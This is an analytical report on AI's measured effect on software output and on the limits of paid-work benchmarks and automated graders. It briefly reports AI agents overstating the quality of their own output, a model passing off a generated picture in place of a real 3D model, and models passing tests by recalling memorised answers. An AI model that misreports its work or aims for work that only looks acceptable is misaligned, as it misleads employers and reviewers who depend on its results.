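Here *θ* is how heavily a stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* is how easily more output from that previous stage can make up for limited human effort. The autocomplete data are best fit by a *θ* of 0.75 and a *σ* of 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for limited reviewing. With these values, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. After all five later stages, releases would rise by about 9%.

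The 9% figure assumes that human effort at every later stage stays fixed, and it is based on tools from 2022 that only helped write code, so it is not a ceiling on what AI can do. Supervised agents have already raised releases by more than that, apparently because they also help with later stages.

The data have other weaknesses. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so because they were about to be busy. Adopting Docker, a programming tool without AI, was also associated with 23% more commits, so part of AI's measured effect may reflect this timing. The study covers only public projects, and its release figures exclude most developers because they had published nothing in the weeks before adoption. Release counts can also miss increases in output, because a team that publishes on the first of every month makes 12 releases a year even if each now contains more.

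App store data provide a partial check. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. This would count against the AI tools if the extra apps are poor, but not if people just have no time for more apps.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers one software company, whose chief technology officer ordered staff in June 2025 to double output with AI. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the share of changes that undid an earlier one did not rise. The changes also became larger, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

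He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 46%, not the full doubling, to each developer's own use of AI. They estimated this by comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, and they can't determine how much of it came from AI.

The extra work ended up with the reviewers. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. This matches the O-ring argument's prediction that human attention becomes scarce once code is easy to write. But the company responded by expanding automated review from 19% to 84%, and quality held up by this study's measures.

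Those measures are rather coarse. Programmers undo a change when it visibly breaks something, but they may never undo a design that makes the program harder to modify next year. He and his colleagues acknowledge this. They also treat their result as close to a best case, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Even at this company, the gain was 44% in code from 2022 or later but only about 12% in older code, which is too small to distinguish from no gain. Older code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, which would fit the argument about tacit and context-dependent work. But it also uses older technology, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

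The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues measure work only up to the pull request, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang still find sizeable gains at that stage. Neither study shows that the extra code was worth as much to customers as the code programmers used to write.

### Redesigning the job around AI

All of these calculations start from the job as people do it now. The best reply to the argument that scores don't add up is that a company adopting AI can reorganise the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that looks for the cheapest way to arrange a sequence of steps. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps in one go, with the data scientist checking only the report.

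Much of the saving comes from not having to check the work. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, and the AI starts again whenever the check finds a mistake.

| Step | By hand | AI success rate | AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the data | 60 minutes | 95% | 21 minutes |
| Analyse it | 20 minutes | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Draft the report | 60 minutes | 95% | 21 minutes |

If each step is judged separately, the person should do the analysis and the AI the rest, for a total of 62 minutes of human time. But if the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the AI succeeds 72% of the time and the person spends an average of 28 minutes checking. Giving the AI the analysis therefore saves human time, even though a person does that step faster. An employer who kept people on every task where they outperform the AI would miss this saving.

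The weakest assumption in the argument is the example's premise that the final check can catch a mistake from any of the three steps in the same 20 minutes. If the AI fetched last year's sales figures by mistake, the report could still read well. Redesign works best where a bad result is easy to recognise, but a hidden fault in Ford's designs could take years to appear.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues find some support for their model in data on how people use AI. The steps AI does tend to be adjacent, and AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model supply it. They also found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had put in order. This shows that people already hand over work in blocks, but not that the redesigned jobs produce better work.

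If they are right, reversals may be weaker evidence about AI than they seem. In their model, better AI can make little difference for a while and then make a complete reorganisation worthwhile. An employer that put AI into an unchanged job and gave up after six months tested AI only within the old arrangement. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output took ten months to double, and the review process changed a great deal during that time.

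Better models strengthen the case for redesign because they make longer chains practical and leave fewer requests to people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on later stages, but their figures show little sign of this so far. With autocomplete, commits rose 36% and releases rose 10%. With supervised agents, releases rose twice as much as with autocomplete, but commits rose three times as much. The release estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap widened, and the developers in the study adopted their agents in 2025, so the results may already be different with the newest models.

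## What benchmarks of paid work leave out

Some benchmark designers have tried to get closer to real jobs by building tests from work that people do for pay. Brand and Burnham examined three of these benchmarks, GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. They concluded that very high scores would mean people handing many more tasks to AI, much as programmers already do, but would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions. Their main reason was that the benchmark tasks are too self-contained.

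### Where the tasks come from

For GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the full set of 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. In one task, a service representative at a government agency has to answer a question about a retirement savings plan. The AI looks up the plan's rules on the web and writes an email.

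Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, built the APEX-Agents benchmark around client projects that its experts acted out. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 projects, with one expert playing the client (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). Their emails, spreadsheets and slides became the material for 480 tasks. In one, the AI must decide whether data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under EU privacy law.

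APEX-Agents tasks are usually said to take a human two hours each, which is probably a little high. The experts who wrote the tasks estimated 1.8 hours on average. When other experts did a fifth of the tasks from scratch, they took about 1.4 hours per task, while the estimate for those same tasks was 1.7.

Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the Remote Labor Index from finished freelance projects. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each freelancer handed over the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The 240 projects took an average of 29 hours, with a median of 11.5. One of the longest took 60 hours and involved turning photographs of a pair of earbuds into a 3D model and five short animations.

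These projects are the most realistic of the three sets in one respect, because clients paid for most of them. Experts wrote the GDPval and APEX-Agents tasks for those benchmarks, drawing on their own work.

### What the AI receives and who judges the result

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
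| Material supplied | A request and only the files needed | A request and about 166 files, many irrelevant | A client's brief and only the files needed |
| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Work returned | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | A written answer in 88% of tasks, otherwise a file | Mostly designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | An AI model with a list of criteria | Trained human evaluators |

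The judges also apply different standards. GDPval's experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. On APEX-Agents, the AI passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task, and tasks have four criteria on average. The Remote Labor Index reports an automation rate, the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues told the evaluators to imagine themselves as a reasonable client deciding whether to accept the AI's work.

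Scores on the three benchmarks are therefore not comparable. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a paper on an AI agent system, contrasts GDPval's emphasis on the quality of a finished product with APEX-Agents' emphasis on sustained work under strict completion criteria. An analysis with one wrong figure might still beat a professional's on GDPval, but it would fail on APEX-Agents if the criteria included that figure.

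### Scores from September 2025 to November 2026

When Patwardhan and colleagues published the first GDPval results in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, counting ties. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. The best score on APEX-Agents rose from 24% in January 2026 to 30% in February. Several generations of models have come out since, so neither February figure is a good guide to what AI can do now.

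The January results for APEX-Agents also show how inconsistent the models were. The leading model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 13.4% on all eight attempts. An employer usually needs the work to be right the first time and can't easily tell which attempt succeeded.

The Remote Labor Index has changed the most. In October 2025 the best AI agent, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Freelancers had charged $1,720 for those six, 1.2% of the total fees, so Manus had succeeded on cheaper projects than average. In February 2026 the best rate was about 4%.

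In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed about 16% of the freelance projects it was tested on. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the rate as 15.8%, while the newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, which seems to explain the difference. Success on 35 of 218 projects gives 16.1%, and 38 of 240 gives 15.8%. The evaluators probably finished the other 22 projects later and found three more successes.

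That record lasted only a few months. *Claude Fable 5.2*, from Anthropic, reports an automation rate of 41.3% for the new model, or about 99 projects, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) dates the announcement to 9 November and warns that the figure does not mean AI will remove 41.3% of the world's jobs. The best systems still fail on more than half of the projects, but the 2.5% figure is now badly out of date as evidence that AI can't do freelance work.

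The type of output probably affects scores more than how long the projects take people. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates do not fall as human working time rises, which makes it less likely that the early scores were low partly because of project length, as Brand and Burnham had thought. Early on, models did well at audio editing, logos, reports and charts that only needed code, and badly at work they had to check by looking at it, such as architecture and games.

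### What each design choice removes

Some omissions are deliberate. Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. Other omissions result from the test's design.

A complete brief removes the work of finding out what somebody wants. Mazeika and colleagues went back to freelancers for missing details so that each brief would be complete. GDPval's requests also specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. To see how much this detail helps, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, on average. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models may cope better. A person would probably also do worse with a vague request, but could ask what it meant.

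The AI can't ask questions, because all three benchmarks consist of a single exchange. The instructions for the Remote Labor Index include "Do not ask any questions", and those for APEX-Agents rule out requests for help or clarification. This removes negotiation, which matters if, for example, a client asks for a cheerful logo, dislikes the first draft and realises they wanted something simpler. A good designer would have shown them three rough sketches before doing any detailed work, but a benchmark counts only the detailed work.

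The single exchange can also make the test harder for AI than the original job was for the freelancer. The freelancer may have revised the work several times after hearing from the client, but evaluators compare that final version with the AI's only submission. This puts an AI that uses feedback well at a disadvantage, though the rule also hides any weakness an AI has in dealing with clients.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't require the AI to search for relevant facts, because it can assume that any file it receives has something to do with the task. Brand and Burnham consider this fairly realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business, but much less so for office workers, who have to manage many files and systems at once.

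APEX-Agents restores some of this mess. Its folders contain duplicates, half-finished work and material about other projects, and the folder for the data breach task includes files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws from outside the EU. An AI system that uses the wrong law will fail, as a careless junior lawyer might. But Vidgen and colleagues made sure every folder contains all the files its tasks require, so the AI never has to notice that a document is missing and work out who might have it. Brand and Burnham could not say how closely this constructed mess resembles the mess in real work.

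Isolating a task from the job removes company policy and history. In another GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client, using a price list and international standards. At a real manufacturer, the manager might also know that the company never undercuts its distributor in that country, or that the last quote to this client went unpaid for a year. If the task doesn't mention such facts, the AI can't lose marks for ignoring them.

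For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. Core activities such as financial modelling and legal research took 47%, and the benchmark's tasks are based on these. Meetings and other communication took 28%, and the rest went to administration, learning and unproductive time. An AI system that passed every task might therefore cover less than half of the working week. The core activities also included some client contact, which the benchmark doesn't test. But the figures are the respondents' own estimates, and some of the meetings might be unnecessary if AI did more of the work.

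The Remote Labor Index also excludes customer service, human resources, project management and quality testing, because its developers wanted projects that one freelancer could finish alone and that an evaluator could judge immediately by looking or listening. They also left out work such as search engine optimisation, where the results take time to appear. The remaining projects are mostly design, video, audio and 3D modelling, which are poor tests of whether AI can replace call centre staff.

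This selection sometimes works against AI. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and they would have provided little information. Including them would have raised the score. Nobody knows what the automation rate would be on a random sample of remote work.

A small test at Epoch AI suggests that the missing context still matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The evidence is useful because the tasks came from a working organisation, but it covers only one employer. The overall result also doesn't show whether the models fell short because they lacked context or for other reasons, such as ordinary mistakes.

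### Why designers accept these limits

Benchmark designers want to give every model the same test and get the same result if they repeat it. A live client would make this difficult, because they might give one model a helpful answer and the next a vague one. Web access also causes problems. Brand and Burnham found that two of GDPval's public tasks depended on web pages that were no longer accessible, and that about 5% of tasks were written as if a past period were still in the future. A model asked to forecast the energy market for early 2025 can now look up what happened. Vidgen and colleagues turned off web search in APEX-Agents to keep the results repeatable.

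Benchmarks also leave out private information. OpenAI told GDPval's contributors not to submit personal or confidential information, and substituted fictional details for any that reviewers found. The Remote Labor Index blurred clients' faces, changed company names and excluded most legal work. These precautions are reasonable, but they may make the tasks simpler, because much of what makes a real case difficult, such as an employee's medical history or an unusual contract clause, is information that a company can't publish.

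Expert grading also takes a lot of time. For the first GDPval results, each model did the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model at more than an hour each, or about a year of full-time work. The evaluation would take even longer if an expert also had to play the client and answer questions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* notes that manual grading already makes it difficult to test new systems often. Automated graders are cheaper but less reliable, especially on the newest models.

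The designers are mostly open about these limits. Patwardhan and colleagues write that their GDPval results are "not intended to inform or justify personnel decisions", including decisions to fire people.

### How a weak setup can understate AI

Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. A model can't edit a video or open a spreadsheet by itself, so testers put it inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. If the scaffold is poor, the model scores below its real ability, a problem called under-elicitation.

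The first tests on the Remote Labor Index probably had this problem. According to Brand and Burnham, the models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. One scaffold ran on Linux, where Photoshop and other popular design programs don't work. Another strongly encouraged models to use a particular video generator that was bad at writing text, so a model could fail because of the generator's flaws. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects in one scaffold and 0.8% in another, a difference of only about two projects.

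The setup was only part of the explanation, though. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety told Brand and Burnham that they had installed more software and considerably extended the time limit before testing Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%.

For the July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety improved the setup much further. It ran each model in its developer's coding agent (Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's) and added a tool for seeing the screen, clicking and typing. The agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

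The Center for AI Safety also added a loop in which one agent criticises another's work:

1. A worker agent reads the brief and produces the files.
2. A critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the files in response.
4. The critic checks them again, and the loop continues until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out.

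The critic loop is meant to correct for worker agents, which tended to be too optimistic about their own output. It restores some of the checking that colleagues do informally in an office, but not negotiation, because the critic has only the brief and can't determine what the client really wanted.

It is hard to say how much of the rise from 4% to 16% came from the new setup, because the models improved at the same time. The Center for AI Safety did not publish a score for an older model in the new setup, which would have helped separate the two effects. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 got most of the same advantages as Fable 5 and scored only 6.3% and 8.3%, so a good scaffold was not enough to reach 16%.

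In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of tools more cleanly by keeping the models the same. On APEX-Agents, they compared specialised office tools with a plain command line, where the model writes its own commands and short programs. Opus 4.8 passed 24.2% of tasks with the specialised tools and 30.0% with the command line. GPT-5.5 passed 23.3% and 28.3%, respectively.

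The experiment by Mak and colleagues only partly supports Brand and Burnham's suspicion that the specialised tools in APEX-Agents were holding models back. With both the command line and the specialised tools, Opus 4.8 scored 29.8%, almost the same as with the command line alone. Having no command line lowered the models' scores, but the benchmark's standard setup already lets models run code. Mak and colleagues also used an altered version of the benchmark, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 30% from February.

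The effect was much larger on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company with 17 AI coworkers that answer chat messages. Opus 4.8 passed 24.1% of tasks with specialised tools and 50.6% with the command line. Mak and colleagues designed the specialised tools themselves, and another set might have worked better. Even so, an employer who tried the model only with those tools would have thought it about half as capable as it was.

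Sometimes a better prompt is enough to fix a model's mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that more than half of GPT-5's PDF files on GDPval contained stray black squares. They told the model to check its work by converting files to images and looking at them, and the squares disappeared. Together with improvements to the scaffold, this raised its win rate by about five percentage points. A human employee might also hand in a badly formatted report the first time, but a manager would point out the formatting and expect the next report to be better.

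The choice of tasks can also lower scores. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks tried them on leading models and then made them harder. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but the model that scored 30% would probably have scored higher on ordinary tasks from the same jobs.

### Which company cases match an omission

| Work the benchmarks leave out | Company case | Did AI fail at it there? |
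|---|---|---|
| Using company policy and customer records | Klarna's assistant could not explain rejections | Yes, at first |
| Finding requirements that the brief omits | Ford relied on written design requirements | Probably, but Ford published no example |
| Avoiding faults that take years to appear | Ford's veterans look for parts that might fail | Probably, for the same reason |
| Handling sensitive personal cases | IBM sends them to people | Unknown, IBM chose not to let AI decide |
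| Negotiating over several exchanges | None | Not reported |
| Searching through messy files | None | Not reported |

Klarna's case is the clearest match, but also the least worrying, because its assistant was later able to give these explanations. The three benchmarks supply the facts a model needs or make them available, so a model could score well on all three and still be unable to answer a customer whose record it can't use. Klarna's assistant may also have been bad at long conversations, which a benchmark of single exchanges wouldn't reveal, but nobody has documented that it was.

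Commonwealth Bank isn't in the table because none of the omissions explains its mistake about call volumes. Even a benchmark that included angry callers, missing records and a long company policy manual would not have predicted how many people would call.

Two of the benchmarks don't cover IBM's sensitive cases, because the Remote Labor Index excludes all human resources work and GDPval excludes personal information. However, IBM chose to keep those cases with people.

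Ford's case is the best example of what the benchmarks leave out. The Remote Labor Index includes product design and 3D modelling, but its evaluators look at the files in a web viewer, and in the first tests they spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison. That was long enough to spot a crude drawing or a missing file, but it would not be long enough to find the wire from the earlier example that is 7 mm too short when the engine rocks, particularly as the engine's movement isn't mentioned in the brief. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as AI work improves, because the remaining faults will be harder to see, but more time would help only with faults that an expert can find in the files.

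## When work passes the test but an employer would reject it

To avoid the cost of expert grading, many benchmarks use automated graders. These are usually software tests for code and AI models for documents and designs. Researchers have compared both kinds of grader with people who graded the same work, and both accepted a good deal of work that the people rejected.

### How tests grade code

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the grading works. Each problem starts from a bug report or request that programmers have since dealt with. The AI gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it writes a change without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two sets of tests:

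1. Tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed.
2. Tests that pass on the old code and should still pass, to catch damage elsewhere.

The AI's change has to pass every test. This check is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it covers only what the program does in situations that somebody thought to include. It doesn't assess how the code is written, which matters to whoever has to modify it later.

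*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a benchmark built by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. The AI has to write one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. All the lines currently go to the same place, so the user sees the right message and a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line will be saved. Under the benchmark's criteria, bypassing the function in this way is a reason to reject the code.

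### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026 METR (2026) measured how often maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, would reject AI-written code that passes the tests. It recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would accept each one or ask for revisions. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. About 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 seem to be failed changes included as a check.

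The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes for the same set of problems. The projects had originally accepted all 47, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68%. Maintainers differ in their standards, and they were working without the automatic checks they normally use. Most of the rejected human changes were probably close, because on average the maintainers rated the human work as 90% of the way to acceptable.

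Without this human baseline, readers would blame the AI for rejections that came from strict or inconsistent reviewers. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human work. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's work, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%, meaning that its work is accepted half as often as human work was by the same reviewers.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores. Before it, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps can be worked out by writing *T* for the test score and *M* for the maintainers' acceptance rate:

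*T* − *M* = 34.9

*T* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2

This works out to a test score of just under 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or just over 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

The baseline is uncertain because 47 reviews are a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap is clearly real, but METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, so its size is known less precisely than the reported decimal place implies.

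### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. Others fixed the problem but broke something else, or didn't properly fix the problem. The tests should have caught the last two kinds of failure, so the maintainers' objections weren't just a matter of taste.

The reasons for rejection also show progress that isn't visible in the acceptance rate. Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems that the older model got wrong outright, its solutions failed only on code quality. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

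METR did not tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, shows why that was sensible. It asked how willing they were to accept a change that had passed a project's automatic checks. For every type of change, more reviewers marked the AI-written version down than marked it up. For refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does), 146 reviewers marked it down and 21 marked it up.

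The maintainers may still have recognised AI-written code by its style, or remembered a human change already in their project. If they accepted the human changes because they remembered them, the baseline is too high and the true gap is smaller.

But hiding the source also removes reasons for rejection that exist in real projects. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that reviewers of AI-written changes value a clear statement of who is responsible for the code. A maintainer might therefore reject a good change because nobody can explain it or will look after it.

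### What the study can't settle

As on the Remote Labor Index, the AI had one attempt without feedback, while people could usually revise their work. METR says it is not claiming that the models can't pass review, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

The evidence is too weak to show whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates was growing, shrinking or staying the same. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which might suggest that developers were mainly making their models better at passing tests. But when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

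The choice of grader also affects a model's time horizon at 50% success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated about 50 minutes using the tests but eight minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

In a smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of those four included adequate new tests, and three had formatting problems.

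The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each of those four changes, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to do one of the tasks from scratch. Four changes are far too few for a reliable figure, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects. Even so, the estimate suggests that an AI system could save most of the labour on a task without producing anything an employer could use as it is. The saving depends on keeping somebody who can find and repair the faults.

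### Newer models and stricter tests

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with 2026 models, though test scores have risen since. Vals AI, which runs its own evaluations, now lists SWE-bench Verified as an archived benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 solves at least 90% of the problems in every category of task length. It is not known how many of those solutions a maintainer would accept.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer for GPT-5.5. It collects requirements that reviewers raised in real projects. In one case, a programmer added a feature to the Python library Pydantic by changing a format that other people's programs might use. The feature worked, but the reviewer asked for a new option instead, so that existing programs wouldn't break.

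They built 303 repair tasks from such comments. Each task has ordinary tests and a separate test of the reviewer's requirement. They ran every task twice, once telling the model about the requirement and once not.

| GPT-5.5 | Told the requirement | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the ordinary tests | 74.9% | 75.6% |
| Passed the ordinary tests and met the requirement | 52.8% | 41.3% |
| Share of test-passing repairs that broke the requirement | 29.5% | 45.4% |

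The ordinary tests alone would make the two versions look equally good. Telling the model about the requirement removed about a third of the hidden failures, so those were probably due to missing context. The other two-thirds remained, so an employer using this model would still need a reviewer even with better instructions.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because He, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair would break the requirement. They also didn't test human programmers on the tasks, and a newcomer to a project who hadn't heard of the requirement would presumably break it fairly often too.

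FrontierCode, the benchmark with the warning messages, is designed to grade code as a project's maintainer would. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and listed what they would require before accepting a change. The grader runs ordinary tests, limits how much code the AI may change, and uses an AI model to judge style and design. It also runs the AI's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't be checking the fix.

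In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A change earns partial credit for quality only if it meets every essential requirement. The scores can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the tasks are different and deliberately hard. They are also becoming outdated, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0.

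Developers do accept plenty of AI-written code. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined changes to build files, which control how a program is put together, and found that projects merged a high share of them with few edits. These changes may be easier to make than bug fixes. The paper also warns that AI-written build code can introduce new flaws and needs checking, so acceptance doesn't prove quality either.

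### Tests that reject valid work

Tests can also be too strict. For its review of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly in the tests. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

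The tests for one of these problems load a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't mention that name. A programmer who solved the problem with a function called "read_annotation" would fail before the tests checked any of the program's behavior. This is like a client rejecting an accurate report because they expected a different file name.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model struggled with them. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, though the unaudited problems may also have flaws.

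This finding is compatible with METR's study, in which maintainers looked at some of the changes that had failed the tests and found wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 problems, because a change can be wrong even if the tests for that problem are unfair. However, METR did not choose its 27 problems at random, and its main result counts every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. If the tests wrongly rejected much more good work than METR found, the real gap between test scores and acceptance is smaller than METR reported.

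Unfair tests don't always lower a model's score, because the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required an option with a particular name, which the model's reasoning shows it remembered from the software's history. A model wouldn't have this advantage when working on an employer's private code.

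OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. The best models score 80.3% on the benchmark, so if about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

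Some of those passes probably came from tests that were too lenient. In 9.4% of all the tasks, human reviewers most often chose lenient tests as the main fault, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's review with AI agents. In other cases, the model may have remembered the answer or guessed well. A high score on this benchmark therefore includes some undeserved passes, and some correct solutions were marked as failures.

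### An AI judge for design work

No software test can determine whether a client would accept a logo or a floor plan, so the Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI agent could replace them. The agent opened the tested AI's files and the professional's in real applications, inspected both, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version.

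The Center for AI Safety first adjusted the judge's strictness until its combined acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, so that match is not evidence that the judge works. The real test was whether the same setting would work for two newer models.

| | Human evaluators accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
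| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

On 240 projects, these rates mean that people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's submissions and the judge accepted 43. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the submissions that the judge accepted. An employer that relied on this judge to approve GPT-5.5's work would mostly send clients work that a human evaluator had rejected.

The judge was much better at ranking the models. Its order closely matched the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its scores also correctly showed that newer models were better, but greatly exaggerated the improvement. The newer models succeeded about six times as often as the older ones when the judge graded the work, but only two to three times as often when humans did.

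One project shows how such mistakes can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and produce the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 instead made an attractive picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who liked the picture would discover the problem when they asked to see the room from the door.

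To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the shapes. The Center for AI Safety points out that AI agents are still weak at operating this sort of software, so an AI judge has the same weakness as the AI it grades. The Center doesn't report how the judge scored this project, but the example suggests why a judge that seemed accurate on older models could fail on newer ones. When most AI work is visibly bad, the judge can reject it from the pictures alone. As the pictures improve, more of the remaining faults are in places the judge doesn't check.

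OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval. The Center for AI Safety notes that it agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other. An agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes cancel out. If a grader wrongly accepts five pieces of work and wrongly rejects five others, its total is still correct. If it wrongly accepts ten, it agrees with experts just as often but makes the AI look better than it is.

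### Using graders together

Passing a test makes code worth reviewing but doesn't replace the review. An AI judge can help an employer choose which of several models to try. Neither tests nor AI judges can establish how much of the work the employer could use, which is what matters for deciding how many people to keep. People have to measure that, but they don't have to grade all the work.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 documents and an AI judge accepts 180 of them. Reviewers check a random 50 of the 180 and accept 20, or 40%. They also check 50 of the 820 that the judge rejected and accept one, or 2%. The estimated number of acceptable documents is then

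0.40 × 180 + 0.02 × 820 ≈ 88

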